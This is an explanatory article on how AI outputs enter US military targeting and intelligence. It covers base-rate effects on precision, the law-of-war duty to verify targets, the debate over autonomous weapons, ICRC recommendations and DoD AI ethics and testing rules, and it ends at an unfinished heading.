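# Verification requirements for military AI in targeting and intelligence

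## How an AI output becomes a target or an intelligence judgement

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and intercepted communications for possible targets, to sort and summarise reports, and to recommend what to do next. The software makes mistakes, and these can kill civilians. Verification requirements are rules, in force or proposed, on what someone must check before a commander or an analyst acts on the software's output. Some come from the law of war and others from defence ministries, alliances and intelligence agencies. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed more.

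Misidentification is an older problem than AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a US strike in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, and another in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians, including seven children, after a misidentification. Armed forces had procedures for checking targets before they had software to suggest them, and an AI output now enters partway through those procedures.

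### From a detection to a strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual since replaced by a later edition, describes the US targeting procedure in six phases, which can overlap. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, staff match weapons to those targets, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result.

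Suppose a drone films a compound at the edge of a town, and software marks a truck in the yard as a missile launcher. The truck is now an "emerging target", meaning the detection is good enough to evaluate but normally needs more intelligence. Staff can pursue the target at once, pass it to a slower planning process, keep watching it or drop it. They can also put it on the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools.

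An analyst looks at the footage and accepts or rejects the label. If the analyst accepts it, operators point other sensors at the yard to confirm what the truck is and exactly where it is. This step should end in positive identification, the required degree of certainty that the object is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification by its methods, such as visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems, and don't express the required certainty as a percentage.

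Staff then open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the truck. In US doctrine, a target is something that performs a function for the adversary. The folder therefore has to explain what the truck does for the adversary, which a label on an image cannot show.

The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means examining whether staff have understood its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. Doubts from the agencies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Whether or not the target is vetted, a board or similar body must validate it by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that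 state when troops may use force).

Military lawyers advise on these questions, and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. The doctrine does not allow a decision based on casualty numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Otherwise the commander approves, rejects or amends the target list. Before the strike, the unit confirms that the truck is still there, still correctly identified and still worth attacking. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

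The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which works from plans. For targets that turn up during current operations (usually the current 24 hours), such as a truck that could drive away, the doctrine provides a faster route called dynamic targeting. The same general standards of rigour apply, but the file may hold less detail when the weapon is released. A single aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles can carry out nearly the whole sequence. Two approved targets can therefore have received very different amounts of checking.

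### Where the software comes in

AI can now contribute to most of these steps. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for targeting, computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target and a person validates the label. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A checker has to look at different things depending on the kind of software that produced the output.

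An image classifier labels objects in a picture, such as a launcher. A person can quickly check the label by looking at the same picture, but can check only what the picture shows. It may show a building's roof and the cars outside, but not whether the people inside are planning attacks or treating patients.

Software that scores people gives an analyst nothing comparable to look at. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, as a database that turns phone metadata, social-media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person. To check a score, an analyst has to go back to the records and ask whether they have an innocent explanation, as they often do. Aid workers, for example, can look like fighters in the data. An article on Just Security, a law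 and policy site, points out that aid workers travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, use a lot of communications equipment and stay in regular contact with armed groups to avoid being hit.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise documents, answer questions and suggest courses of action. CSIS cites a former chief technology officer for Maven who described models that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. Such an output is two steps removed from the sensor. If some of the detections were wrong, the errors carry over into a fluent sentence about enemy movements, and whoever checks it has to trace it back through the detections to the images. Language models can also invent content. The US military knows of this weakness but does not yet have a sufficient fix, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to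 "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

Many AI outputs go into intelligence reports and never reach a target board. The company Primer markets a tool that filters intercepted audio, translates it and reduces it to bullet points. Wood and colleagues warn that poorly trained software of this kind could flag a harmless local expression as suspect. They add that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake, and that only the consequences differ. But a mistake in an intelligence report may also end up affecting targeting. An analyst can copy the bullet point into an assessment, and months later someone else can cite the assessment in a target folder as if it were independent corroboration.

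### From an error rate to one flagged person

How much checking an output needs depends on how often outputs of its kind are wrong, which the usual statistics don't show. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, of whom 200 are combatants. If it finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 670 people, and 490 of them are not combatants.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
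|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Each of the 490 flagged civilians is a false positive. Recall is the share of combatants the system flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are combatants, here 180 of 670, or about 27%. The system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise accuracy of about 95% even though nearly three in four of the people flagged are civilians.

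The cause is the base rate, the share of combatants in the population. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1 here, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among combatants. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. Written with $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of civilians wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), it is:

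$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \times b}{r \times b + f \times (1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

Precision therefore changes when the same software is used in a different place. If half of the 10,000 people were combatants, as might happen at a military base, precision would be about 95%. If only 20 were combatants, it would be about 3.5%. To reach 90% precision in the original population without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. A stricter threshold for flagging people helps up to a point, but beyond that the system also misses more real targets.

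People are bad at this calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) reviews the research and reports that counting in whole people, as in the table, makes it easier. Even so, only 56% of participants in one well-known experiment solved a medical version presented that way. Inconsistent definitions add to the difficulty. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found four different formulas in use for "false alarm rate". Three of the formulas in circulation would give the invented system a rate of 5%, 10% or 73%, so a quoted error rate means little unless it is clear what it is a share of.

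Corroboration can remove many of the false positives. Suppose analysts check all 670 flagged people against a second source whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, and this check keeps 90% of the combatants and wrongly passes 10% of the civilians. That leaves 162 combatants and 49 civilians, a precision of about 77%, so almost a quarter of the people still on the list are civilians. If the second source draws on the same phone records as the first, it will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and many more of the 490 civilians will stay on the list.

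### Three things called verification

People use the word "verification" for three activities that take place at different times and answer different questions.

System testing, which official documents call test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), happens before fielding and again after each change to the software. It produces figures such as the 90% and 5% above. The output check comes later and concerns a single claim, such as whether a particular man is a combatant or a particular building is a command post. Review after the strike examines what the weapon hit and whom it harmed.

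Even after a system passes its tests, someone still has to check its outputs. In the worked example, even if the test figures are correct, they don't identify which of the 670 people are the 180 combatants. Checkers can use the figures to decide how sceptical to be.

The test figures may also not hold in the field. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that it is almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield, where terrain changes and civilians move. A system's use can also change. Maven began as a tool for analysing video and operators later used it for targeting, so an approval for the first use might not cover the second. Assaad and Dorsey also suggest that Lavender could in principle pass the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. They think the problem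 is less the design than how a force uses the output.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems in targeting into stages, and false positives can arise at each one. Legal qualification determines what kinds of people a force may attack. Classification sorts individuals into those kinds, and identification and location connect the classified individual to an actual person and place. Testing the classifier mostly checks the classification stage. It will not reveal that the developers defined "fighter" too broadly or that a tracked phone has changed hands. Wolf concludes that attackers must verify at every stage, as far as feasible.

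Buyers may acquire an AI system without establishing that its outputs can be checked. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting AI through one of the processes the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) uses to buy software. The department's wider policies set expectations for human oversight, but the study found no fixed mechanism in the instruction governing this process to verify, before the programme enters its execution phase, that the software makes meaningful oversight technically possible.

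Review after the strike comes too late for the people at the target, but it is the only one of the three that can reveal how often approved targets were wrong. To do so, it has to check whether the target was correctly identified. Battle damage assessment measures physical and functional damage, and a strike can score well on both even if it destroyed the wrong building. For that reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list a separate assessment of collateral damage among the products of the final phase, but it would still miss the error if assessors assumed the original identification was correct. Outsiders have also looked for patterns over time. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced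 harm. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, but the rise is evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Every system described so far is a decision-support system, which analyses data and offers people detections, assessments or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons, including missiles that home in on radar stations, have existed for decades. Newer ones use AI. Wood and colleagues describe a Ukrainian drone module that can continue to the target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

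The distinction between AI that supports targeting decisions and autonomous weapons matters because many rules on military AI cover only the latter. Retired US general David Deptula draws a similar line. He told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, that what matters most is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. But AI in a supporting role can still contribute to a great deal of force. The same article reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, that the US military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

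That works out at about one target every three minutes, though any checking may have taken longer, since planners can prepare folders for known sites long before a war. Still, the rate shows why having a person at the end of the process is little assurance by itself. With an autonomous weapon, the main worry is reliability, because no one will intervene. Wood and colleagues see a further danger in decision support, where people may hand the software the hard part of the judgement while formally keeping the decision. Psychologists call one version of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) discusses it alongside the opposite error, distrusting the machine too soon. In an account published by GZERO Media, Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking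 "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them.

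## The duty to verify targets in the law of war

An officer who accepts a target suggested by an AI system still has a legal duty to verify it. The duty comes mainly from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do "everything feasible" to check that the targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. Combatants are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

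The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, breaks the duty into four tasks. In the earlier example of the truck that software has marked as a missile launcher, the attacker gathers information about the truck, judges how reliable the information is and decides whether the truck is legally a military objective. Finally, the attacker confirms that the truck in the crosshairs is the one that staff examined, a task Sari calls individuation. He stresses it because the duty concerns the particular object under attack. Missile launchers are lawful targets as a class, but someone still has to check whether this truck is one.

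Courts have taken the same approach. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The trial judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, staff must keep reassessing a person or object against current intelligence even after it is on an approved target list. Article 57(1) adds a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians. That duty applies throughout military operations, so it can cover staff who compile target lists long before anyone plans a strike.

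### Feasibility and doubt

The Protocol does not require attackers to be certain of their targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had drafted a version requiring them to "ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets, but delegates rejected it as unrealistic. Many states define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. For example, a commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance patrol, or another unit's need for the same drone. Whether an attacker has broken this rule therefore depends on the precautions taken, not on whether the strike hit the right building.

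The duty to do what is feasible still includes some preparation. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and the answers Sari collects differ widely.

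| Authority | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt gives the target the benefit of the presumption |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest belief held in good faith, which excludes mere speculation |

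These differences would matter in the invented example of the 10,000 people. A person the software flags has only a 27% chance of being a combatant, which fails the Norwegian test. A match in a second, independent source raises the chance to about 77%. That passes the Norwegian test, but it would be hard to claim reasonable certainty about a group in which nearly one person in four is a civilian.

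Sari thinks there is no fixed threshold of certainty to find, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. His approach suits a soldier under fire better than it suits a software developer, who has to set a numerical threshold before knowing either.

### What binds the United States

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it is bound by customary international law but not by the treaty. Customary law arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes the duty to verify targets, and the US Department of Defense accepts the substance of that duty. Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in July 2023, attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that their targets are military objectives. The first precaution it lists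 is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind that assessment. The manual defines "feasible" in the usual way, as what is practicable in the circumstances.

The 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual changed the department's position on cases where a target's status is in doubt. Earlier editions denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. They may not attack a man merely because he is of military age. The department derives this presumption from the general principle that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, not from Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, which bind only parties to the Protocol. The manual does not set a percentage for how certain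 commanders must be, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The legal standing of the other two provisions is less certain. The ICRC study lists constant care as customary law, but the US government has criticised the study's methods, so the listing does not settle the matter for the United States. Assaad and Dorsey say the Article 36 requirement to review weapons is arguably customary too. The US Department of Defense has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed, so in practice the requirement's customary status matters less than which systems a review has to cover.

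### Whether a machine can do the verifying

Lawyers disagree over whether a machine may carry out part of the duty to verify targets. They argue mainly about autonomous weapons, where nobody examines the individual target before the strike. The answer also affects how much checking a force could leave to decision-support software.

Sari starts from individuation, the question of which particular object the duty to verify applies to. If the duty applies to the specific object under attack, nobody can complete it before that object is found. An operator who launches a weapon to search for its own targets doesn't yet know what it will strike. Before launch, the operator can decide that a class of objects is lawful, describe that class to the weapon and set how close a match must be. Only the weapon can confirm that a particular object belongs to the class, and only after launch.

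Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this. The article places the duty on people who plan or decide upon attacks but does not restrict the tools they use to fulfil it. He concludes that a force may leave all four tasks to a machine if the machine can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. But if people could feasibly do these tasks with greater confidence, they must take part, other things being equal.

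Sari's first example is based on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Before launch, people decide that such radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set the confidence required for a match. The munition then gathers the signal, assesses the match and singles out the radar. Sari considers the machine's share of the task modest here, because the signal it detects is the feature that defines this class of target.

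The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, uses a camera and software trained to recognise types of target. In its standard use, the pilot selects the type and assigns a target to each bomb. The manufacturer lets users set their own rules on whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a similar system that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides the attack among them. This system would do more of the verification, and on less direct evidence, because it would rely on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. It would also have to track the chosen vehicle until impact. Sari concedes that if the system could adjust its own target descriptions, it would begin to revise the legal judgement that people made before launch.

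The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that machines may perform technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Users of an autonomous weapon can do this only before activating it, so they must make sure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active. They can do so only if the weapon's use is tightly limited. The ICRC would therefore restrict these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

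It gives practical reasons for this distinction. A weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to identify as lawful targets, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it to a sensor, and a fighter who is wounded can become protected within seconds.

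In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his paper, Sari argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. The ICRC accepts that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. It also holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation. If the weapon picks its own targets, the machine must therefore gather information after activation. Sari adds that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if people must make every legal determination before activation and nobody can single out the target until afterwards. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

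Sari is right about the timing, because a judgement about a class cannot verify an object that nobody has found. But the ICRC can answer his dilemma by treating the later match as a technical task. The duty is to do what is feasible, and a person who sends a weapon into an area of sea where only enemy warships can match its profile has already made a legal judgement about whatever it will hit. Sari replies that matching mixes fact and law, and the ICRC has not explained clearly where it would separate the two. For the Harpy, the dispute is largely about labels, since on either view people define the lawful class in advance. The dispute matters more for objects whose status depends on their current use, such as a civilian van that soldiers have borrowed for the day.

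The presumption of civilian status is a harder problem for Sari. He argues that a machine gives effect to the presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. But a confidence score usually measures how closely something resembles the stored profile, so a van borrowed for military use may score just as high after it is returned to its owner. Sari answers that this is a question about the quality of the system, not about who or what applies the rule. His answer relies heavily on tests and performance standards that he acknowledges states still have to write. Damian Copeland, another lawyer he cites, thinks that words such as "doubt" in the Protocol refer to human thought, so a state may require a person to perform those functions. The draft text on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva does not settle the disagreement, because its phrase about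 human "assessment of legal obligations" can support either reading.

### When the information comes from decision support

With a decision-support system, staff know the specific target before anyone releases a weapon, so a person can carry out all four tasks. The ICRC requires a person to judge whether the attack is lawful. Sari's approach will usually lead to the same result if human checking is feasible and makes verification more reliable. He allows an exception where checking would take so long that the military advantage would be lost. A headquarters under pressure may be tempted to apply this exception too broadly.

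The ordinary tasks of gathering information and judging its reliability apply to AI outputs too, since Article 57 contains no separate rule for software. The attacker therefore needs some idea of how often the system's positive identifications are wrong in similar conditions. General accuracy is a poor guide to this, as the worked example showed. If nobody has measured the error rate in such conditions, the attacker has less reason to trust the output and more reason to look for other evidence.

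Data can be out of date in two ways. The facts about the target may have changed, for example because a headquarters has moved and families now live in the building. The model's training data may also be old, so the software may misinterpret even a current image. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) points out that training data can lose its value quickly once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

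Other sources matter because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a second source is often available. The Danish manual requires several types of information, preferably independent of each other. Formal procedures can require less than the law does. Sari cites Merel Ekelhof, who found that a single intelligence source may in some circumstances satisfy the procedure for positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. Staff could then complete every step on their checklist and still fall short of the legal duty. An officer who attacks based solely on an AI output is what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp" and fails to weigh all the information reasonably available.

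The time available affects what checks are feasible. If a missile launcher is about to drive away, a two-minute check can be legally sufficient. If the target is a fixed building and the only reason for haste is that software proposes targets faster than staff can examine them, the attacker can usually postpone the strike, so a fuller check remains feasible. Extra computing power may even raise the standard of checking required. Kimberley Trapp, another lawyer cited by Sari, argues that states have to develop their capacity to gather information in line with their resources. By that reasoning, a force that can afford software to find targets would struggle to claim that it could not afford the means to check them.

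### What the Red Cross recommends

The ICRC does not oppose decision-support systems as such. It thinks careful use of them could help forces comply with the law, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising the emblems on hospitals. An annex to its submission contains preliminary, non-binding recommendations.

Armed forces should ask whether to use an AI system at all, given the task and the available data, before asking how to use it. The ICRC would rule out any role for these systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It would also rule out feeding their target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. In other cases, forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed.

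Several recommendations concern the user interface. Developers should avoid overwhelming users with information and should let them challenge an output. Users should be able to understand how the inputs led to the output, how much weight each dataset carried and how current it was. They need this information to judge whether an output is reliable, and an interface that showed only a box around an object and a confidence percentage would leave most of it out.

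The ICRC asks developers to simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour in tests, and to study how users respond to the system, including their tendency to trust it too much. Developers should test again when the intended use changes, when a modification alters how the system works, or when reviews of real operations show disappointing results. They should also record the limits of their tests and tell users about them, particularly if they tested a system only in simulation. The ICRC calls for especially stringent reliability standards but gives no figure, so a ministry could accept the recommendation and still set a lenient standard.

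Testing each system separately may not be enough. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in the first can spread through the rest, for example when a language model summarises another system's faulty detections.

### Why a weapons review may not help

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A decision-support system does not itself apply force, so a ministry may regard it as an intelligence tool or ordinary office software and never send it to the lawyers who review weapons. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may not learn that the system was never reviewed.

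The ICRC reads the article more broadly. It considers software that influences how forces use their weapons part of the "method" of warfare, and says states must review it when it forms part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon. It also asks states to consider reviewing every AI system involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. Assaad and Dorsey describe practical problems that remain even for states that accept this reading. Some civilian products are adapted for military use, and reviewers may learn little about that use from the product's original purpose. Some models also change after deployment, and Assaad and Dorsey suggest that continuous or repeated reviews may be necessary.

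A system can also pass a proper review and then contribute to unlawful attacks. Reviewers consider how forces would normally be expected to use it, whereas Article 57 applies to each attack. Suppose reviewers approve software that scores people for links to an armed group, on the understanding that an analyst will investigate every name. If commanders later give the analyst only a few seconds per name, the software is the same, but the attackers are no longer doing everything feasible to verify their targets. Assaad and Dorsey make the same point about Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, as they do about Lavender. They add that such systems make it harder to comply with the law because they generate so many targets so quickly.

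The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias and the pressures of combat. That would improve the review, but reviewers can only estimate the pace of work, which commanders may change during a war. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, wants to go further. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules are in place.

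## The US Department of Defense AI ethical principles and the testing rules built on them

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but it does not specify how well software must perform before they rely on it. In the United States, that decision is largely up to the Department of Defense, which adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and later built testing rules around them. The principles apply in and outside combat, so they cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020) gives the example of software that scans aerial images for targets.

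### The five principles

The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. Over about a year, the board held public listening sessions, consulted experts and ran two practical exercises with defence leaders and personnel. It made its recommendations in October 2019 and explained them in a supporting document, *AI Principles*. The Department of Defense kept the five headings but edited the text under them. The table condenses the official definitions from its *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

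| Principle | Official definition |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation that auditors can examine |
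| Reliable | AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | AI fulfils its intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

For a targeting system, the "responsible" principle implies checking the people who use it. The board argued that commanders and operators can bear responsibility only if they have the training and information to understand how a system behaves. An analyst reviewing a truck that software has marked as a missile launcher should therefore know roughly how often the software mislabels trucks. The official definition is deliberately vague and sets no minimum for that knowledge or for the time an analyst spends on each label. The board borrowed the word "appropriate"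 from the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, and it quoted US diplomats who had defended the word in 2016 on the ground that no single level of human judgment suits every system. The department also dropped the "outcomes" of AI systems from the board's list of things for which people remain responsible.

The board expected "equitable" to matter less in combat than in tasks such as choosing whom to promote, because in combat the department already intends to harm its adversaries. That reasoning overlooks civilians whom software misidentifies as adversaries. A system that scores people might wrongly flag aid workers, or the residents of one district, far more often than other civilians. Testers could look for this by comparing false positive rates between groups. The definition doesn't require that comparison or indicate how large a difference would be acceptable.

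Applying "traceable" requires checking the records for which data trained the model, which version is running and where it performs badly. The board's draft expected only technical experts to have this understanding. The department widened it to "relevant personnel", which could include the analyst who accepts or rejects a label. But the definition covers how a system was built and how it works in general, and does not require a log of individual outputs. A force could therefore hold complete design records and still be unable to reconstruct why the software flagged a particular man.

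"Reliable" is the principle closest to system testing. It implies testing a system before fielding and again when its use changes, as Maven's did when it went from analysing video to supporting strikes. The principle sets no limit on errors. In the invented example of the 10,000 people, 73% of those flagged were civilians, and the wording alone would not rule that system out if testers had measured its performance within a defined use.

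To establish that a system is "governable", testers have to check whether it can detect problems and whether operators can switch it off. The definition does not specify who decides to switch it off or how many errors should prompt that decision. Switching off a decision-support system is only a partial remedy, because its earlier outputs may already be in target folders and intelligence reports, and someone would have to find them.

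### How the principles became test requirements

The department first assigned its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate work on the principles, as the centre explained in *A Closer Look*. In 2022 the department published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, its plan for putting the principles into practice. It followed in 2023 with a toolkit that organises the work by stages of a system's life, from design and development to deployment and use.

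*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, draws on the principles, the Pathway and the toolkit. It requires testers to evaluate AI-enabled systems against all five principles and refers them to the toolkit for specifics. Each programme's test strategy must document how the system meets the principles. The department's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on writing requirements that testers can check.

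The manual sets binding requirements for operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how lethal weapons and platforms are and how well they survive attack. It applies the general rules in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) to AI. Developmental testing happens earlier, while engineers can still change the design cheaply, and the department's guidebooks for it are advisory. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends tests of "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves. A guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) adds adversarial testing and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that use evidence to show a system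 is fit for its task.

### What a test plan must contain

Much of the manual concerns data. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second and assess the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers also need an independent dataset that the developers never see and that shares no items with the other three. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include examples unlike the training data. Without it, a model could score well on images similar to its training data and then fail on images of unfamiliar terrain.

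The test strategy must include "data cards" and "model cards", short documents that describe where the data came from and what the model can and can't do. Testers must also record which of their data are real and which are synthetic, when developers retrained the model, and how the system responds to attacks such as corrupted training data.

The strategy must report precision and recall as well as accuracy, which is an improvement on a vendor's accuracy figure. But precision depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system assesses, so high precision on test data full of combatants would not carry over to a town with few of them. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, which would reveal this problem if testers included the base rate in the comparison.

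The manual does not set a minimum level of precision. Each programme defines its own performance requirement, and developers retrain the model until it meets it. Two targeting systems could therefore pass the same kind of test with very different error rates. A single minimum for all systems would be hard to defend, because more errors are acceptable in a system that suggests where to point a camera than in one that nominates buildings for attack. Still, the department could have set a minimum for each kind of use, or required programmes to justify their chosen figure by the harm an error would cause. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors, but it does not use that evaluation to set a limit on errors.

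Testers must also find out whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. The manual envisages cognitive and even physiological measurements of operators. One useful test would be to give analysts a known number of false labels at the pace of a real operation and count how many they accept.

Testing continues after fielding. The test strategy needs a plan to monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for more tests. Test organisations must support timely detection of data drift, which occurs when the data a system receives in the field shift away from the data it was trained on. They must also support reverting to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

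The manual's largest gap is its exclusion of generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers an image classifier that draws a box around a truck but not a language model that summarises thousands of such boxes. Despite this exclusion, the manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", the invented content for which language models are known.

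### Who can refuse to field a system

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing. For programmes on the director's oversight list, the director must approve any departure from the manual. The director also approves the strategies and plans for any required live-fire tests, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The director can delay a programme by withholding approval. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has a similar power over the developmental test strategies of the largest programmes under developmental oversight.

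The manual gives neither official a general veto over fielding. The "milestone decision authority", the official who approves each stage of a programme, decides whether the programme proceeds, informed by the test results. This official can therefore accept the risk and let the programme proceed after a poor result, unless another rule prevents it. The testers' independence matters because an unfavourable report is their main means of influence.

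In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The manual's requirements stayed the same, but the office had fewer people to oversee how programmes met them.

### The January 2026 strategy

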